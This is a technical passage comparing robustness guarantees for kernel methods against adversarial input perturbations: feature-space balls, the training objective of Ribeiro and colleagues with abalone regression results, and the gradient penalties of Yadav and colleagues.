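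The table's polynomial entry has a different fault. The proof shows that every input within δ in feature space lies within the printed radius, but a guarantee requires that every input within the radius lie within δ in feature space. For the kernel (xy + 1)² at x = 0, with δ = 0.1, the printed radius is about 0.39, but changing the input by that much moves its feature-space point by 0.57. The correct radius is only 0.071. Neither fault affects the inclusion argument, which Ribeiro and colleagues state in terms of feature-space distance, or their experiments, which attack the inputs directly.

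The conversion also depends on how smooth the kernel is. Under the exponential kernel exp(−‖x − y‖), an input change of 0.1 moves the feature-space point by 0.436, compared with 0.0999 under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. A defender who uses the exponential kernel needs a much larger δ to cover the same change. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case, a kernel that equals 1 if two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to the input then moves the point by √2, so robustness to moves smaller than √2 gives no guarantee for altered inputs.

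### How loose the guarantee can be

Take a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and let f = φ(x₀), a single bump that peaks at x₀ with a score of 1. Suppose the attacker can change the input by at most 0.1, which corresponds to δ = 0.0999. Because ‖f‖ = 1, the feature-space adversary can lower the score to about 0.9 or raise it to about 1.1. An attacker limited to real inputs can lower it only to e^(−0.005) ≈ 0.995 and cannot raise it, because no input scores above 1.

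The adversary's two extreme points, 0.9φ(x₀) and 1.1φ(x₀), have no pre-images because every realisable point has length 1. A realisable point at distance δ from φ(x₀) has a score of 1 − δ²/2, while the adversary can reach 1 − δ. The adversary can therefore lower the score 2/δ times as much as the attacker can. This factor is about 20 here and grows without limit as δ shrinks.

This example also contradicts a theorem in the appendix of Xu and colleagues. They claimed that for any kernel that decreases with distance, the highest score a real input can reach equals the highest score the feature-space adversary can reach, if δ matches the permitted input change. For the bump, these scores are 1 and 1.1. Their proof assumes that real inputs can come arbitrarily close to any nearby point in feature space, but in general only weighted sums of the points φ(x) can do so, and most such sums have no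 pre-image. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, rejected the theorem with a counterexample. Wu and colleagues correctly restate it as an inequality, but they also describe the adversary's range as tightly covering the attacker's, which is far from the case for the bump.

For other functions, the bound is exact. Let x₁ = x₀ + 0.1 and take

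f = (φ(x₁) − φ(x₀))/δ,

which also has length 1. The score is −0.0499 at x₀ and 0.0499 at x₁, so changing the input from x₀ to x₁ raises it by 0.0999. This is the most that the feature-space adversary can achieve, because f points in exactly the direction from φ(x₀) to φ(x₁).

The two examples use the same kernel, input and permitted change, and their functions have the same length. Only the slope of f at x₀ differs. A small input change h can alter the score by about h times the slope. With a Gaussian kernel, the slope of f never exceeds ‖f‖/σ, and the feature-space bound in effect uses this maximum at every input. The bump is flat at x₀, while the second function is almost as steep there as its length allows. How much the bound overstates the danger therefore depends on the learned function as well as the kernel.

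### Training against the feature-space adversary

Ribeiro and colleagues build the worst case into training. Their method chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)².

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a penalty δ²‖f‖² like the one in kernel ridge regression, and a cross term proportional to ‖f‖ times the average absolute error.

Training directly against input changes requires a search for the worst change to each example, and the search may stop at a local maximum. The closed form removes this search. Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the new objective by using the fact that (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1. With η fixed for each example, the problem becomes a kernel ridge regression with weighted examples. The algorithm alternates between solving that regression and updating the weights. An example with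 error r gets the weight 1 + δ‖f‖/|r|, so examples that the model fits well count for more. A small constant keeps the weights from becoming very large when an error is close to zero.

They tested the method on five regression datasets. The one they discuss in most detail involves predicting the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from eight physical measurements. The scores below are R² values. A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. The ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.1, and the ℓ∞ attack can change every measurement by up to 0.1.

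| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input-space training, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input-space training, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Feature-space training, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

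(The default δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the training set grows.)

With δ = 0.01, feature-space training loses almost no clean accuracy and does much better under both attacks. Raising δ to 0.1 improves the result under the ℓ∞ attack but lowers the clean score from 0.56 to 0.38. The same increase in δ lowered the clean score by a similar or greater amount on two other datasets, from 0.40 to 0.16 on wine quality and from 0.65 to 0.45 on US crime rates.

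The advantage under attack varies. On the crime data, the default version scored 0.44 under the ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, compared with 0.21 for both kinds of input-space training. On the diabetes data, the scores under the ℓ2 attack were 0.31 and 0.29, a difference well within the variation between resampled test sets.

Surprisingly, training against a feature-space adversary protected better against input-space attacks than training against an input-space adversary did. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is because the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The abalone results fit this explanation, since input-space training hardly improved on ordinary kernel ridge regression, possibly because it failed to find a robust solution. But the training radius may also have been too small. The paper's text gives a radius of 0.05, half the size of the larger test attacks, while its results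 table gives 0.1.

Stronger regularisation could also explain much of the gain. Feature-space training shrinks ‖f‖, which limits the effect of any input change. The kernel ridge regression in the comparison also penalises ‖f‖, but cross-validation set the strength of that penalty to maximise accuracy on clean data. A ridge regression with a stronger penalty might have been just as robust. Comparing the two methods at equal clean accuracy would test this.

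The guarantee may not explain the result either. Under a Gaussian kernel, δ = 0.01 covers an input change of 0.1 only if σ is at least 10. Even then, the guarantee limits the damage to δ‖f‖ but doesn't ensure that the remaining error is small.

These experiments test only regression, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification, which a detector needs, to future work. The earlier method by Wu and colleagues does cover support vector machines.

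### Penalising input gradients instead

Yadav and colleagues say that modelling the attacker with a ball in feature space is "often over-conservative". They are criticising earlier methods for support vector machines, including the one by Wu and colleagues, but the criticism applies equally to Ribeiro and colleagues, who use the same kind of ball. Yadav and colleagues instead penalise how steeply the score changes with the input at each training example.

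If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, a linear approximation puts the largest change in the score at

ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ = ε Σⱼ |∂f/∂xⱼ|,

since the attacker can push each pixel in whichever direction does more damage. For two classes and the logistic loss, Yadav and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example. This objective is convex in f, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The penalty treats the two functions from the looseness example very differently. It is zero for the bump at x₀, where the slope is zero, and close to the full feature-space bound for the steep function.

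Because the objective now depends on slopes as well as values, the solution is a weighted sum of both the points φ(xᵢ) and the derivatives ∂φ(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ, which are the directions tangent to the surface of realisable points. A picture with 784 pixels therefore contributes 785 coefficients instead of one. With ten classes it would contribute 7,850, but Yadav and colleagues reduce this to 804 by making the classes share their derivative terms. However, the multi-class problem is no longer convex, and their algorithm solves it only approximately.

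The main weakness of the penalty is that it uses the slope at a single point. For the bump f = φ(x₀) with σ = 1, the three ways of measuring the largest fall in the score at x₀ compare as follows:

| Largest input change | Estimate from the gradient | True largest fall | Feature-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.485 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.393 | 0.887 |

The feature-space bound is always too high, but the gradient estimate measures the slope only at the training examples. A model trained with it could therefore be flat at those examples and steep a short distance away, and the estimate would not detect this.

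Yadav and colleagues note that the error of the linear approximation vanishes for small ε. But on FashionMNIST they trained with ε = 8/255, which lets an image move by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.88. That is 0.22 kernel widths at σ = 4 and 1.76 at σ = 0.5, the two ends of the range they searched, so the approximation could be poor for narrow kernels. Even so, fooling their gradient-trained machines took larger changes than fooling any other model in the study. They did not train a machine against the feature-space adversary, so their results don't show which method protects better.

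Bounding the gradient over a whole region can also give a guarantee. In the support vector machine example with σ = 1, the slope is never steeper than 1.14 within a distance of 0.75 from the input 0. The score can therefore fall by at most 0.75 × 1.14 = 0.855, which is not enough to bring it from 0.865 to zero. This guarantees a safe distance of 0.75, slightly larger than the 0.698 guaranteed by the feature-space argument. A bound on the slope is easy to find for a one-dimensional input, but much harder to find for an image with hundreds of pixels.

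In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) had already derived lower bounds on how much an attacker must change a particular input to alter its classification. They used this analysis to design a penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, for kernel methods and neural networks. In their experiments, it improved robustness with little or no loss of accuracy.

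The feature-space guarantee applies even to inputs such as byte strings, which cannot change continuously as gradient methods require. Suppose a detector uses the normalised 3-gram kernel and an attacker replaces five well-separated bytes in a 1,000-byte request. If all the 3-grams involved are different, the request's feature-space point moves by about 0.17. If the request is more than 0.17 from the boundary, the detector will therefore classify it the same way, whichever five bytes the attacker replaces in this way. But if the attacker can append another 1,000 bytes with entirely different 3-grams, the point moves by about 0.77, and a guarantee for that distance would be much harder to achieve.
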